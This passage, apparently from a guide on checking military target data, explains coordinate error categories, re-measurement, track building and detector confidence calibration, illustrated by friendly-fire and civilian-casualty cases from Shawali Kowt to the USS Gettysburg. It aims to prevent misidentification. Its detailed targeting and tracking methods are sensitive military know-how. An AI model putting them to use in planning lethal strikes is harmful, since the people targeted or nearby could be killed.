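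A stated error can be misread even when it comes with a probability level. The US Air Force guide distinguishes absolute accuracy, which includes all errors, from relative accuracy, which covers only the measured distance between two features and leaves out systematic errors. If a satellite image is shifted 20 metres to the east, an analyst can still measure the gap between two hangars on it to within a metre, but that one-metre figure can't be used to predict where a bomb aimed at either hangar would land. Army records may also give a "TLE90". *Target Location Error 90* (Wood, 2016) illustrates this as a three-dimensional region, so it isn't interchangeable with the horizontal CE90.

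Some coordinates are reported without an error. The Joint Chiefs don't generally require controllers to state an error category before an attack, but do ask them to communicate the error when it will significantly affect the chance of success. A blank field may therefore be within the rules, but a reviewer should treat the error as unknown rather than small.

Format mistakes are easy to make because the wrong version often looks normal. For example, someone might read a latitude of 31 degrees and 37.20 minutes as 31 degrees, 37 minutes and 20 seconds. Since 0.20 minutes is 12 seconds, this moves the point 8 seconds north, or about 250 metres. The digits of a military grid reference mark the south-west corner of a square, which is one metre across for a ten-digit reference, 10 metres for an eight-digit reference and 100 metres for a six-digit reference. If software pads a six-digit reference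 with zeros to make ten digits, the result looks accurate to one metre but can be up to 141 metres from the object.

The Joint Chiefs tell staff to verify the datum before a deployment or mission and to confirm it with the centre that coordinates air support. A reviewer who finds no datum in the record should ask for it.

### What the error categories allow

The Joint Chiefs sort target location error into six categories, based on the CE90. The table lists their distances for each category, and the last column adds what each category means for a reviewer looking at a built-up area.

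| Category | CE90 | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–6 m | The coordinate usually singles out one building, but not one of two vehicles parked side by side |
| II | 7–15 m | It singles out a detached building with open ground around it; in a terrace it may mark the house next door |
| III | 16–30 m | It marks a compound or a small group of buildings, and other evidence has to show which one |
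| IV | 31–91 m | It marks a block, and is a place to start looking |
| V | 92–305 m | It marks a neighbourhood, and finding an object of the right type there proves little |
| VI | Over 305 m, or a large elliptical error | It can't single out a building, and if the error is elliptical the reviewer needs the ellipse itself |

A category applies to one coordinate, and a system may not achieve its best category on a given target. The aircraft in the earlier worked example would produce a Category III coordinate looking down at 60 degrees, Category IV at 30 degrees and Category VI at 10 degrees. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a portable imagery tool that may be capable of Category I, but not for a vehicle in a field that the tool's stored images depict poorly. In another of their examples, a targeting pod capable of Category II may not achieve it on a covered trench that barely shows up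 on the sensor. A record that reads "Category II system" therefore does not give the reviewer the category of the coordinate being checked.

The accuracy a coordinate needs depends on what is near the target. The Joint Chiefs advise against delaying an attack to refine a coordinate that will already produce the desired effect. They say that a conventional battlefield with a clear front line may need less accuracy than a dense city, where they suggest mensuration. The advice against delay is sensible if the only concern is hitting the target, but a weapon large enough to destroy a launcher despite a 40-metre error can also destroy a nearby farmhouse. Elsewhere in the same manual, the Joint Chiefs tell controllers to use all available means to make sure the location is accurate, which gives someone a basis in doctrine for requesting another measurement near houses.

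### Measuring the point again

The American standard for a second measurement is mensuration, in which certified staff use validated tools to measure a point's latitude, longitude and elevation and state the error. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the rules in an August 2022 instruction, *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation*. That instruction still governed the work in June 2026, when the Air Force issued new rules for its own units in *Support to Unit Level Targeting*.

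Under the 2022 instruction, coordinates that come only from sensors or targeting nodes (roughly, stations that turn incoming sensor data into targets) do not count as mensurated. This rule covers a position that an AI targeting system calculates from a drone's camera, however many decimal places it has. If the record calls such a position "mensurated", the reviewer should ask who measured it, with which tool and from which images.

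In the classic method, an analyst views two overlapping satellite images, taken from different angles, together to see depth. The analyst places a marker on the chosen point, such as the corner of a roof, and software works out where the two lines of sight cross, which gives the point's elevation and horizontal position. The images come from a database whose positions the mapping agency has already adjusted as a whole, and each block has its own accuracy figures. An analyst can also match a fresh drone picture to the stored images and read the position from them. Either way, the new coordinate can't be more accurate than the stored images. The Joint Chiefs want staff to understand and report the errors of both the images and the measuring process.

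Anyone who measures points for weapons that fly to a coordinate needs certification from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or a programme it has accredited. The Air Force has three levels of training (initial, on the job and regular practice to maintain the skill) and states that completing the first two does not certify an analyst. For practice, analysts can measure operational points, local training points or a standard set of test points. A unit needs a waiver from the Air Force's intelligence chief to use measuring software other than the designated program. Analysts in combat units must also evaluate target data from higher headquarters and validate its geographic part.

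For points already in a database, the 2022 instruction sets up quality control. Staff re-measure about 10% of the stored points, 90% of those must pass, and records more than five years old are due for review. In a database of 5,000 points, this means 500 new measurements, of which 50 may fail. If the points that nobody re-measured are of the same quality, another 450 of them are also bad, and nobody knows which. Small databases are harder to judge. One with 50 points needs only five new measurements, and if a fifth of its points are bad there is still about a one-in-three chance that all five pass. Passing the review is good evidence about how a team works, but much weaker evidence about the point that someone is going to attack tonight. (Nor does a new measurement of an old point reveal that the building has changed its use.)

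Mensuration is also of little help with an object that isn't in the stored images, such as a lorry that arrived this morning. The analyst may be able to locate it relative to a wall or road junction that appears in both the stored image and the new one, but an empty field may have no such landmark.

### Whether two positions agree

Two measurements of one point almost never coincide, so the reviewer needs to know how large a gap the stated errors can explain. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve and are equal in all horizontal directions, the test is

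D² = d² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where d is the distance between the two positions and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations on each axis. D² is the squared normalised distance, which measures the gap against the errors. If both positions describe one point and the errors are independent, the chance of a value at least as large as D² is exp(−D²/2). Setting that chance to 1% gives a limit of 9.21.

Suppose a drone reports a target with an error of 10 metres on each axis, an analyst measures it with an error of 5 metres, and the two positions are 40 metres apart. Then

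D² = 1,600 / (100 + 25) = 12.8

which is above the limit. A correct pair would be this far apart only about once in 600 times, so the two positions probably do not describe the same point. With these errors, any gap over 34 metres fails.

The formula uses standard deviations, but records usually contain a CE90, so the reviewer has to divide each CE90 by 2.146 first. If the reviewer enters the CE90 figures, 21.5 and 10.7 metres, directly, D² comes out at 2.8 and the mismatched pair passes by a wide margin.

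If the error is an ellipse, the direction of the gap matters as much as its length. The sensor in the earlier worked example had variances of 1,554 square metres along the line of sight and 314 across it. An analyst's measurement with a 5-metre error adds 25 to each. A 60-metre gap along the line of sight then gives 3,600 / 1,579, or 2.3, which passes. The same gap across the line of sight gives 3,600 / 339, or 10.6, which fails. If the record gives only "31 metres east, 31 metres north", a 60-metre gap gives 3.8 in every direction, and the reviewer will miss the one that should fail. Including height adds a third term and raises the limit to 11.34, but that term may be the first sign that a height is in the wrong datum.

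The test may fail because the two positions belong to different objects, one of the stated errors is too small, or one position contains a bias or a blunder. Comparing other targets from the same sensor helps identify the cause. If the targets are all off by a similar distance in the same direction, the likely cause is the sensor or the datum. If only this one is off, somebody has probably measured a different object.

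Nobody should average the two positions. Software that merges reports commonly gives each a weight proportional to 1/σ². In the example, that would put the target 8 metres from the analyst's position and 32 metres from the drone's, with a stated CE90 of under 10 metres. If the reports were about two different buildings, the merged point could be in the street between them, with a better accuracy figure than either report's.

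Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the drone and the analyst had measured two different houses 20 metres apart, the test at the 99% limit would detect this only about 15% of the time. A stricter limit of 4.61 (the 90% level) would detect it about 46% of the time, but would also wrongly flag one correct pair in ten. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, that would mean 34 false alarms daily instead of three or four. Large measurement errors also make the test easier to pass. With an error of 100 metres per axis, two positions can be 300 metres apart and still pass. Only more accurate measurements can improve detection without adding false alarms.

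### Two feeds from one sensor

The test also assumes that the two errors have nothing to do with each other. If they have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap between the two positions on one axis is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Two reports that rely on the same camera mount and satellite receiver might each have a typical error of 10 metres on each axis, with a correlation of 0.95 between their errors. They would typically differ by about 3 metres on each axis, though each would still typically be 10 metres from the truth. If one report is an exact copy of the other, the correlation is 1 and the gap is zero, however large the error.

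On a platform such as Maven, one drone camera can produce a video feed, a detection, a track, a target nomination and a line in a written summary. A reviewer may be reassured by seeing five entries in the same place, though all five come from one measurement. If the copies are then merged as though they were independent, each one wrongly shrinks the stated error. Two copies of a report with a CE90 of 21.5 metres combine to give 15.2 metres, which moves the coordinate from Category III to Category II without any new information.

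Complete independence is rare, so it helps to ask what two positions have in common and which mistakes their agreement makes less likely.

| Two positions | What they share | What their agreement argues against |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's coordinate and a chat message repeating it | Everything | A typing mistake |
| Two frames from one pass of one aircraft | Camera mount, satellite position, terrain model | A large random error in one frame |
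| Two analysts' measurements on the same satellite images | The position error of the images | A slip by one analyst |
| Two aircraft on opposite sides of the target | Often the datum, the terrain model and any false satellite signals in the area | A misaligned camera or a large terrain error |
| A drone's coordinate and a measurement on stored satellite images | Usually little, unless the drone navigates by the same images | Most errors in the drone's position, pointing and terrain model |

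The way an analyst works can also make the check less independent. If the analyst opens the stored images at the reported coordinate and measures the nearest roof, the result will agree with the report whether or not it is the right roof. It is better to start from the sensor's picture, find the object in the stored images by its shape and surroundings, measure it, and only then look at the reported coordinate.

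The reviewer can then accept the coordinate if an independent measurement agrees with it and the remaining error is small enough for the surroundings. An unexplained disagreement is a reason to refuse it. If the coordinate may well be right but has a large error or rests on one sensor, the reviewer needs more evidence, such as a pass from another direction, a second sensor or a mensurated point. If time is very short, the operator can point the same camera at a landmark whose position is known and see how far off the landmark's calculated coordinate is.

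### The battery change at Shawali Kowt, 2001

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the American and Afghan force that had called for the strike. The force, which was with the Afghan leader Hamid Karzai at Shawali Kowt, near Kandahar, wanted to hit Taliban fighters on a nearby ridge. *First MI Soldier Killed in War on Terror (5 DEC 2001)* (Thompson, 2025), an Army history, reports that an Air Force controller changed the batteries in a satellite-navigation unit shortly before the strike, which reset its coordinates to the unit's own location. Defence officials concluded that the controller then radioed the displayed position without re-entering the target's coordinates, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. Three American soldiers died. The Pentagon initially counted six Afghan dead, while local fighters and Karzai's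 brother put the figure at about 25.

The coordinate was probably accurate to within a few metres, because satellite receivers are best at finding their own position. The stated margin of error would not have revealed the mistake, and a certified analyst who measured the same point again would have confirmed the coordinate. Asking whether the number was the output of a target calculation or the receiver's own position would have caught the mistake.

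Comparing the target's position with the controller's would also have caught the error. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the controller had calculated the distance to the enemy, but the coordinate sent to the bomber was roughly the controller's own position. Software can make this comparison automatically if it has the sender's position, and hold any target too close to the sender until someone confirms it.

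There was apparently also an earlier measurement to compare with. According to StrategyPage (2002), the controller had worked out the target's location in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets a few minutes before, and was redoing it in decimal degrees for the bomber. The same position looks different in the two formats, so someone would have had to convert one of the measurements to notice a wrong number.

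### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 staff, according to MSF's *Kunduz*. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses for the official inquiry, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). According to a summary by US Central Command (CENTCOM), they concluded that the crew did not know they were firing on a hospital, and that the intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away.

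The original coordinate was correct. Afghan troops gave it to the American Special Forces commander on the ground, who passed it to the aircraft through a controller, according to the inquiry findings quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016). But the crew, believing that someone had fired a missile at them, had moved to an orbit 8 miles from the target, which made their targeting system less accurate, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015). At that range, about 13 kilometres, a half-degree pointing error moves the aim by more than 110 metres across the line of sight. When the crew entered the coordinate, the system pointed them at an open field.

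An empty field where a building should be is strong evidence that something is wrong with the position, the equipment or the pointing. The gunship crew needed more evidence and could have got some by flying closer or asking another aircraft to look. Instead, they set the coordinate aside and searched for a large building near an open field, a description from the Afghan troops that had been relayed by radio. The building they found was the hospital. Such a description has no stated margin of error, and many buildings in a city may fit it. The crew's equipment for sending video and electronic messages had also failed, so people on the ground couldn't see which building they had picked. The crew's television sensor operator warned that it might be the wrong one and suggested another.

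Comparing the position of the chosen building with the coordinate from the ground would have exposed the mistake, because the two were about 400 metres apart. A gap that size fails the consistency test unless the combined error is more than 132 metres on each axis, equivalent to a CE90 of about 280 metres. If the aircraft's error was that large, the crew had no basis for choosing among buildings in that part of the city and should not have accepted any of them.

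Comparing the coordinate with the hospital's position would also have worked. According to an American statement in the files of the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2015), MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several recipients in the American and NATO chains of command on 29 September, four days before the attack. By the same account, neither the people who requested the strike nor those who carried it out took appropriate measures to verify that the building was a lawful target.

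### An exact coordinate for the wrong building

The Joint Chiefs define positive identification as reasonable certainty that an object "functionally and geospatially defined" is a legitimate military target, and they name its failure as the primary cause of collateral damage. The coordinate check covers only the geospatial part. If the gunship's crew had sent the position of the building in their sights to a certified analyst, the analyst could have measured the roof's position to within 6 metres, and a second analyst could have confirmed it from different images. The coordinate would have been in Category I, but the check would not have shown that the building was a hospital.

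## Checking moving objects and live tracks

An analyst can't measure the position of a lorry on a road or an aircraft in flight and check it again next week, as they could with a hospital roof. The system shows the user a track, which is a running estimate of where one moving object is and where it is going. Part of every track is a prediction, so a reviewer has to find out how old the evidence behind the symbol is and whether all of it came from one object.

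### How software builds a track

Tracking software repeats three steps each time a sensor delivers new detections:

1. Predict: move the last estimated position forward, using the estimated speed and direction.
2. Match: look for a detection close enough to the prediction to be the same object.
3. Update: move the estimate part of the way towards that detection.

The size of the move depends on how large the errors are. In the standard method, the Kalman filter, the calculation along one axis is

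new estimate = prediction + K · (detection − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the detection. Suppose the predicted position of a lorry has a typical error of 20 metres and the detection one of 10. Then K is 400 / 500, or 0.8, and a detection 30 metres ahead of the prediction moves the estimate forward by 24 metres. The new variance is (1 − K) · P, or 80 square metres, which is a typical error of 9 metres.

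For the matching step, software commonly uses the same squared normalised distance as the coordinate check. With these errors on each axis and the limit of 9.21, it accepts any detection within 68 metres of the predicted point, an area called the gate.

If no detection arrives, because of a bridge, a cloud or a lost data link, the software can keep predicting and the symbol keeps gliding across the map. The error grows with the time t since the last detection:

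σ(t) = √(σₚ² + σᵥ² · t²)

With an initial position error σₚ of 10 metres and a speed error σᵥ of 2 metres a second, the position error grows to 41 metres after 20 seconds without a detection, and the gate has a radius of 129 metres. On a road with a vehicle every 20 metres, that gate covers about a dozen vehicles in each lane. The longer an object goes undetected, the more likely the system is to mistake a different one for it.

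### Swaps, duplicates and misplaced labels

Suppose a rocket launcher and a cement lorry reach a junction from different roads, stop side by side and drive off in different directions. While they are close together, both vehicles are inside both tracks' gates, so the software can't distinguish them by position alone. If it assigns them to the wrong tracks, the launcher's track continues on the cement lorry without a break.

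When a track switches from one vehicle to another, the label goes with it, because systems usually attach an identity to the track and not to each detection. An analyst may have correctly identified a launcher from a good picture ten minutes ago, but if the track has since switched to a cement lorry, the lorry's entry will still show "launcher" and the analyst's approval. To check a label, the reviewer has to find when someone last identified the object itself and replay the track from there. If the track has a gap, or another vehicle came within the gate (the area in which the tracker accepts new detections as the same object), someone needs to identify the object again.

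Two sensors with different biases can report one aircraft at two positions. If those positions are too far apart to pass the matching test, the software starts a duplicate track. This inflates the aircraft count and is dangerous when only one of the tracks carries the friendly identity, because the other looks like a second, unidentified aircraft flying alongside. The software can also make the opposite mistake and merge two close objects into one track, which can hide a civilian car next to a military vehicle.

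Data links create another form of the double counting that the coordinate check has to guard against. Suppose a ship sends its track to an aircraft, whose software relays it back, and the ship's software treats the returning copy as a new, independent report. Each pass halves the variance. After four passes, the stated typical error falls from 10 metres to 2.5 metres, although no sensor has taken a new measurement.

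If the stated error is too small, later detections also fail to correct the track properly. With an error of 2.5 metres for the prediction and 10 metres for the next detection, K is only 0.06, so an accurate detection 30 metres from the predicted position moves the track by less than 2 metres. A detection 35 metres away falls outside the gate, and the software may treat it as a different object and create a duplicate track.

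Engineers can prevent this by keeping a record of where each report came from, or by merging reports with a more cautious rule called covariance intersection:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two reports and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If both variances are 100, the result is 100, so a returning copy gains nothing. In this simple case two independent reports gain nothing either, which is the price of not knowing where they came from.

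### What a delay does

A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so 20 seconds after a sensor reported its position, it is about 330 metres from there. Predicting its movement removes most of this error if the driver keeps going, but increases it if the driver turns off. The table uses the errors from the gate example.

| Age of the last detection | Distance travelled at 60 km/h | CE90 of the prediction if the vehicle drives straight on | Error of the prediction if it turned off at a right angle at once |
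|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 33 m | 23 m | 47 m |
| 5 seconds | 83 m | 30 m | 118 m |
| 20 seconds | 333 m | 88 m | 471 m |
| 60 seconds | 1,000 m | 258 m | 1,414 m |

The software assumes ordinary driving, so the stated error of a track normally comes from the third column. At 20 seconds, it would report a CE90 of 88 metres for a vehicle that might be nearly half a kilometre from its estimated position.

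The sensor's processing, the data link, the time a person takes to read the screen, and the weapon's flight all add delay. A time stamp may record when a message arrived rather than when the sensor detected the object, which leaves out the processing and data link delays. If the weapon then flies for 30 seconds, a vehicle moving at 60 km/h travels another 500 metres, so the weapon needs updated positions during flight, its own seeker, or somebody holding a laser on the target.

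### Flight 752: a picture turned by 107 degrees

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit was a Russian-made SA-15, a vehicle with its own radars and missiles. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterstrike.

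Such a launcher has to know which way is north. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the crew moved the vehicle and did not realign it correctly, which added 107 degrees to the direction of everything on the operator's screen. (Iran's final report put the error at 105 degrees.)

| | On the screen | In reality |
|---|---|---|
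| Direction of the aircraft from the launcher | 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west | 143 degrees, roughly south-east |
| Course of the aircraft | 52 degrees, roughly north-east | 309 degrees, roughly north-west |

The rotated display therefore made an airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport look like something approaching the city from the direction of Iraq. The rotation didn't change the aircraft's distance from the launcher, and the aircraft was flying almost straight at the launcher in both the true and the rotated picture. Every other object on the screen had turned by the same angle, so nothing looked out of place relative to anything else.

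Missile experts consulted for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) said the misalignment also should not have affected how the operator perceived the aircraft's speed or climb. A climbing airliner does not behave like an incoming cruise missile. It is unknown how precisely this unit displayed altitude.

The operator had about 45 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing, though a Guards general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iranian investigators say the operator called the coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting the aircraft, the message did not get through, and the operator fired 20 seconds later without the required permission. The Canadian team could not confirm that the call took place. A second missile followed half a minute after the first.

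Several sources of information could have corrected the mistake. The airliner's transponder was working, and air traffic control was receiving its signals. The military had cleared the flight to start its engines, although the Government of Canada could not establish whether anyone told the launcher's crew. The launcher's own equipment was less certain to help, because Russian sets for querying an aircraft's identity may use a different radio band from civil transponders, and a camera might not have picked out the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Some forces mark civil air lanes by hand on the radar display. If a crew drew those lanes at their true bearings on a display turned by 107 degrees, the airliner would have appeared outside them, which could have made the mistake more convincing. The rotation would not have affected a take-off time from the control tower.

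The simplest way to check the display's alignment was against earlier flights, nine of which had left the airport that night before Flight 752. A single known airliner in the wrong part of the screen would have revealed the misalignment, because an aircraft 10 kilometres away would have appeared 16 kilometres from its true position. The Canadian team thinks the unit had probably been operating for six hours, which gave its command ample opportunity to notice. Iran says the misalignment arose at 04:54, when the vehicle moved 100 metres, and that the unit then stayed on standby until 06:07, seven minutes before the launch. The Canadian team finds this hard to believe of a force on high alert. But even seven minutes were enough to compare one landmark or one known aircraft with the screen.

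### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They queried the object using identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. IFF sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.

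The Patriot software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile, so anyone who took the missing reply as separate confirmation of the missile symbol was counting one fact twice. The other criteria were broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the ones Iraq had.

The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace, but the crew could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

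After that loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to home in on and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

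Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the fighter for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Three crews who use the same kind of radar and exchange tracks can easily make the same mistake. A track from a different type of radar, away from the interference, would have been better evidence than a third Patriot crew's agreement. Time was also short, and Hawley notes that ballistic-missile engagements often leave too little time to ask the Air Force for permission. An Army board thought the officer should have stopped the interceptor after launch, but Hawley considers that hindsight.

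A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that the means of matching tracks between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar aircraft were "simply not there". Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of those sorties, 410 friendly flights would have given no IFF response. Operators had been trained to trust the software under the existing design, and the task force wanted them to have more control.

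### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles from Yemen had been attacking the carrier group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more anti-ship missiles.

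The cruiser's crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and their system tagged the two jets "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The tag meant that no friendly identity had reached the track, and the crew could have read it correctly if they had known the state of their equipment. Link 16, the data link on which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had intermittent faults, including a failure to match IFF replies to tracks from the ships' shared radar network. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system wasn't working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches,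 and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

The carrier could have corrected them, since it was landing the jets. The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from the captain's own crew and poor cohesion in the group as causes. It does not state how long the captain had to decide, but there was time to limit the damage. The carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.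 The crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

### Checks that take seconds

Each of the following checks fits into less than a minute if somebody has prepared the information beforehand.

| Check | What to look at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last detection | The time the sensor saw the object, multiplied by the object's speed | A swap, which leaves the track fresh but on the wrong object |
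| Agreement with a second sensor | A sensor that did not feed the track | An error both sensors share, such as a false satellite position |
| Known friendly and civil traffic | Flight plans, take-off times, aircraft still due to land, friendly patrols | Anyone whom nobody has entered, and everyone if the display is misaligned |
| A fresh look before release | A new picture of the object, next to the one that earned it its label | Whatever changes during the weapon's flight |

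The age of each position comes first because the other comparisons depend on it. If two perfect sensors detect a lorry moving at 60 km/h five seconds apart, they will report positions 83 metres apart, so the software or the reviewer has to adjust both positions to the same moment before comparing them.

When a friendly reply is missing, operators should check whether an aircraft known to be friendly currently shows up as friendly. On the Gettysburg, that comparison might have shown the watch that "unknown" was weak evidence. A fresh look at the track has to include a new detection, because a system can redraw a symbol many times a second without one. It also has to happen before the step that fires the weapon, and the person taking that step needs to know that it fires the weapon, as the F/A-18 case showed.

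The crew can keep checking a target after launch if they can still abort. About 17 seconds passed between the first launch at Flight 752 and the detonation.

### When there is no time left

In air defence, the time for verification is what remains after subtracting everything else that has to happen:

time to check = (d − m) / v − f − c

Here d is the distance at which the radar first detects the object, m the closest distance at which the crew can safely intercept it, v its speed, f the interceptor's flight time and c the time the crew needs to carry out the order. For example, suppose a cruise missile flies at 250 metres a second, the closest safe distance is 5 kilometres, the interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach the missile and the crew needs 10 seconds to carry out the order. If the radar detects the missile at 20 kilometres, 42 seconds remain, enough for a call to a coordination centre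 that answers promptly. At 10 kilometres, only 2 seconds remain. A person who presses the button in those 2 seconds has not verified the target, so the log should not record it as verified.

Most of the protection then has to come from earlier decisions. The Ministry of Defence recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and response after take-off, when there is still time to act on a fault. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. The Government of Canada treats Iran's failure to close the airspace around Tehran as a cause of the disaster, alongside the operator's errors. Commanders can also narrow the criteria for automatic classification and require crews to test the alignment of their equipment on a known object whenever the equipment moves.

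Rules for when a crew gets no answer also matter. Iran's rules already forbade firing without an answer from the coordination centre, but nothing in the launcher prevented it. A stricter rule can leave units unable to stop a real attack. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view effectively took them out of the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

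An attack on a lorry seldom has this kind of deadline. If the lorry threatens nobody in the next few minutes, a crew that can't complete the checks can keep watching it or let it go. The risk of waiting is that the lorry gets away.

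## Reading detections and confidence scores

A label such as "launcher" on a track or a target nomination usually comes from a detector, software that draws a box around part of a picture and gives it a class name and a score. To check the label, a reviewer has to look at the picture and know how often the detector has been right in similar conditions, because checking the coordinate or the track doesn't show whether the label is correct.

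### From a picture to a box

Developers train a detector on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. A single algorithm may need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. Given a new picture, a typical detector then works in four steps:

1. Examine the picture at many positions and sizes.
2. For each one, calculate a box and a raw number z for every class on a fixed list.
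3. Convert each z into a score between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
4. Delete boxes whose best score is below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap heavily, keep only the highest-scoring one.

A z of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. The formula turns any z into a number between 0 and 1, so the score always looks like a probability.

A detector can only assign labels from the list of classes it was trained on. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector that also marked ground graders, which look similar from above. Its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) rose from 81% to 91% when the developers retrained the network with graders as a separate class. A reviewer who sees the label "rocket launcher" should therefore ask which similar civilian vehicles are on the list. If crane lorries are not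 on it, the detector can't identify one and may label it a launcher.

Lowering the threshold puts more real targets and more false alerts on the screen, and raising it puts fewer of both. Users can't see the detections the software has deleted, which matters most when civilians are near a target. A farmyard with no "person" boxes may contain people whose detections scored just below the threshold.

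Early Maven software assessed each video frame separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that in Somalia, the boxes flickered on and off and marked so many things that analysts soon stopped using them. The team also had to choose whether to mark detections with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

Even a correct detection may provide very little evidence of whether an object is a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The detection was correct, but it didn't identify the people in the vehicle. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.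 The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of its detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Training doesn't guarantee calibration. It tends to keep pushing scores towards 0 and 1 even after the detector labels the training pictures correctly, so many detectors are overconfident.

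To measure calibration, testers collect detections under the conditions in which the system will operate, establish what each object was, and group the detections by score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections.

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
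| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |sₖ − aₖ|

where nₖ is the number of detections in group k, N the total, sₖ the group's average score and aₖ the share that were right. In the example it is 0.185, so the scores are about 18 percentage points too high on average. A reviewer who sees 0.95 on this system should read it as about 0.75.

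The groups have to be large enough. With 400 detections, the 0.75 is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, but with only 20 the uncertainty would be about 19 points. Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 1% of the objects in an area are targets, a detector that gives every object a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish targets from other objects.

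In war, it is often hard to find out what an object really was, so developers may measure a detector's accuracy against analysts' verdicts instead. If hurried analysts accept nearly everything, the detector will appear nearly perfect even if it makes many mistakes.

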